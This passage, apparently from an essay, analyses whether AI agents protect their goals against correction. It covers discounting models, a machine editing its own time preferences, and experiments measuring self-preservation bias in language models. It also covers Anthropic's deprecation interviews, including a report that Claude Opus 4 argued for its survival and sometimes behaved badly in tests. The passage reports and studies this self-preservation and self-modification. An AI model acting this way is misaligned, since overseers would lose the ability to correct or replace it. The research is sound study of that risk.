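An agent that gives no weight to its later preferences won't necessarily protect its present ones. It also has to care about what happens later. Suppose the realistic game-playing agent learns that a memory fault is about to replace its function with the one that scores every game as 1. It can repair the fault now at a cost of 1, which is as much as a win is worth to it. The repair would let it go on winning 0.6 of its games instead of 0.1, and so save it 0.5 in each later game. If the agent's discount factor is g, the repair is worth

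0.5 · (g + g² + g³ + …) = 0.5g / (1 − g)

This is more than 1 only if g is above two thirds. The repair is worth 4.5 when g is 0.9, so the agent makes it, but only 0.5 when g is 0.5, so the agent lets the fault happen.

The impatient agent would rather win the later games than lose them, but it doesn't think they are worth a sacrifice today. It gives no weight to the fact that it will come to be satisfied with losing, so it isn't deferring to its later preferences. An observer who saw it do nothing might still conclude that it was happy to let its later self have different goals.

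He could find out by reducing the score an agent loses when it makes the repair. If the loss were 0.1, any realistic agent with g above one sixth would make the repair, including the impatient one. A hedonistic agent wouldn't make it even if it lost nothing, because by its standard the fault raises the score of each later game from 0.6 to 1.

The agent might also decline the repair because it doubts that it will play many more games. If it cares equally about all the games it plays, but thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance of another game after each one, it should use 0.6 in place of g. The repair is then worth 0.75, which is less than the 1 it would have to give up. This agent has no pure time preference and gives its later preferences no weight.

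An impatient machine would do less to stop people from correcting its goals, which might make it seem safer. But it would still protect those goals whenever doing so took little enough effort, and it would be poor at any task whose benefits take a long time to arrive.

### Goals that need correcting

Everitt and colleagues regard resistance to correction as a serious drawback of the realistic agent. If its designers made a mistake in the first utility function, they will want to change it, and the agent will have reason to resist, just as it would if the function were good.

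The same problem can arise when designers want a machine to learn what to value. If learning replaces the agent's utility function, a realistic agent would rather stop learning, for much the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. Hibbard describes Daniel Dewey's alternative, in which the agent starts with many possible utility functions and a probability for each, then revises the probabilities as it observes more. A realistic agent built this way could welcome new evidence, because better probabilities would help it do what it is already trying to do.

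People can treat their own later opinions as evidence in this way, as Aneri could with the views she would form as an experienced officer. The nobleman thinks running an estate will only corrupt him, so he has no reason to treat his later wishes as evidence about what to do with the land. He might do so if he thought the experience would teach him something about what peasants need.

### A machine that disagrees with itself about waiting

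Hibbard assumed that the agent discounts by the same factor at every step. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, ask what a machine would do if it didn't. Their machine gives a reward t days away a weight of 1 / (1 + t). On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it can choose between 16 units that day and 30 units on Wednesday. It values the 16 units at 8 and the 30 units at 10, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday it values the 16 units at 16 and the 30 units at 15, so it would take the 16.

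Miller and Yampolskiy point out that this needn't be irrational as economists usually define the term, since the machine's preferences are complete and transitive at every moment. But on Monday it still has reason to prevent Tuesday's choice, and it may be able to do so by editing its own discounting. It could change the weight to

1 / (1 + t + m)

where m is the number of days since the edit. On Tuesday, m is 1, so the 16 units are worth 16 / 2 = 8 and the 30 units are worth 30 / 3 = 10. The machine waits, as it wanted to on Monday.

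This machine has to edit its utility function to preserve its ranking of outcomes, whereas Omohundro expected machines to preserve the function itself. The edit fixes each date's weight at its Monday value, like the calendar weights that would have protected Alice. Her connections to her later selves gave her no reason to adopt such weights, but the machine has a reason to because they serve its Monday preferences.

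Like Alice with those weights, the machine grows more patient with age. A day's delay halves a reward's value on the day of the edit, but 99 days later it takes off only about 1 per cent. The timing of the edit matters as well. If the machine had put off the edit until Tuesday morning, it would have fixed Tuesday's weights in place and taken the 16 units. (With the original weights, a steady benefit that never ended would have infinite value, so the formula makes sense only for benefits that eventually stop or shrink.)

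Miller and Yampolskiy argue that the machine can't prefer its future preferences to its present ones, since they would then already be its present preferences. This is true of its overall ranking, but that ranking can include a preference about who decides. On Monday the machine might want the 30 units more than the 16, and want even more to let its Tuesday self decide. It would then have no reason to edit anything. Parents sometimes feel this way about a grown-up child whose choices they think are mistaken.

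Miller and Yampolskiy suggest other reasons why a machine might not change its discounting. Its designers may have prevented such changes, it may dislike altering itself, or it may have something more urgent to do. It may also have no reliable measure of elapsed time. Under relativity, a copy that travelled to another star at great speed would experience less time than the original. Suppose both made the edit before the journey, and twenty years then passed for the original but ten for the copy. With time measured in years, a delay of one year would reduce a reward's value by about 5 per cent for the original and 8 per cent for the copy, so the two might disagree about whether to wait.

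They also claim that if a machine's utility function emerged unpredictably from its code, it would almost certainly be inconsistent about time, because most ways of discounting are. This assumes that nothing favours the consistent ones. Omohundro argues that other agents will exploit a machine's inconsistencies, and that a machine able to improve itself will try to remove them first. Miller and Yampolskiy's machine has a reason to make itself consistent even if nobody tries to exploit it.

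### Whether language models favour themselves

The theorems assume that an agent has an explicit utility function. Language models don't have one, so it is unclear how far the theorems apply to them. Researchers have instead asked models to choose between keeping and replacing an AI system.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a slightly better system could replace the one in use. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The systems' test scores did not change between the two roles, so the model's recommendation should not have changed either. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when playing that role but replacing it when playing the replacement.

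The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and most models were above 40 per cent. The models were most inconsistent when the new system was only slightly better than the old one. Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one reduced the rate by 8.7 percentage points in one model, and by 16.5 points in a version that reasons at length before answering. Describing it as a competitor raised the rate by 5 points.

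People who feel less connected to a later self also seem to care less about it, but the models' behaviour may resemble this only superficially. A model that favours whichever system it is playing could simply be acting out its assigned role. The scenarios also compare test scores, so they don't show whether a model would object to a successor with different values.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, asked about values more directly. They took five models and trained separate copies of each to use "I" for one of five things: its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the process currently running, its family of models including future ones, its goal, or its preferences. They trained each copy on 1,200 short exchanges about what it was, with nothing about what it wanted or should do.

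Hao and Ho then asked the copies whether to approve a maintainer's proposal to end or replace one of these things without affecting performance or cost. Copies that identified with their preferences rejected a change of preferences 24 percentage points more often than the models did before this training. Copies that identified with their goal rejected a change of goal 8 points more often. But copies that identified with their family became 17 to 35 points less likely to reject a change to anything else, including their goals and preferences.

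A model that identifies with its successors may still prefer them to resemble it. When Hao and Ho gave the models control over a successor, the original models left that control to the human operator 96 per cent of the time and made the successor a continuation of themselves 4 per cent of the time. Copies that identified with their family made the successor a continuation 48 per cent of the time, slightly more often than those that identified with their goal (44 per cent) or preferences (43 per cent).

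These experiments recorded what models chose in short written scenarios, where nothing real depended on the answer. They also show how easily training can alter such choices. The exchanges Hao and Ho used contained no preferences, yet they moved some answers by 50 points. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a more direct intervention, in which researchers trained models on answers that gave reasons for the models to keep operating. The models whose training answers expressed a personal stake in continuing showed the strongest self-preservation in conversations of up to eight turns, based on 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events.

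A model's stated preference about its successors is therefore weak evidence of a settled attitude. Developers still have good reason to take it seriously, because it may help them predict what the model will do in a similar situation.

### Asking a retiring model about its successors

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released Claude model for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expressed about how people should develop and use future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

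Safety was part of the motive. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 had argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but it sometimes behaved badly when the test left it no ethical option. Anthropic also thinks models might have preferences that matter morally, though it considers this speculative.

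In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to better support users attached to a particular model, and Anthropic partly met both requests. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model was at peace with its retirement but hoped that its "spark" would "endure in some form to light the way for future models".

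Anthropic warns that the context of an interview and a model's trust in the company can both bias the model's answers. Opus 3's answer is also too vague to show how much it would mind if its successors had different values. A successor that shared all of Opus 3's values would fit the answer, but so would one that had only learned something from Opus 3's mistakes.

Anthropic did act on one of the model's requests by giving it a place to publish essays, and it also kept the model available to paying users. Roshni might similarly honour the wishes of someone whose work had helped her. But these steps were fairly easy to take, and they didn't require Anthropic to let an old model decide what a new one should value.
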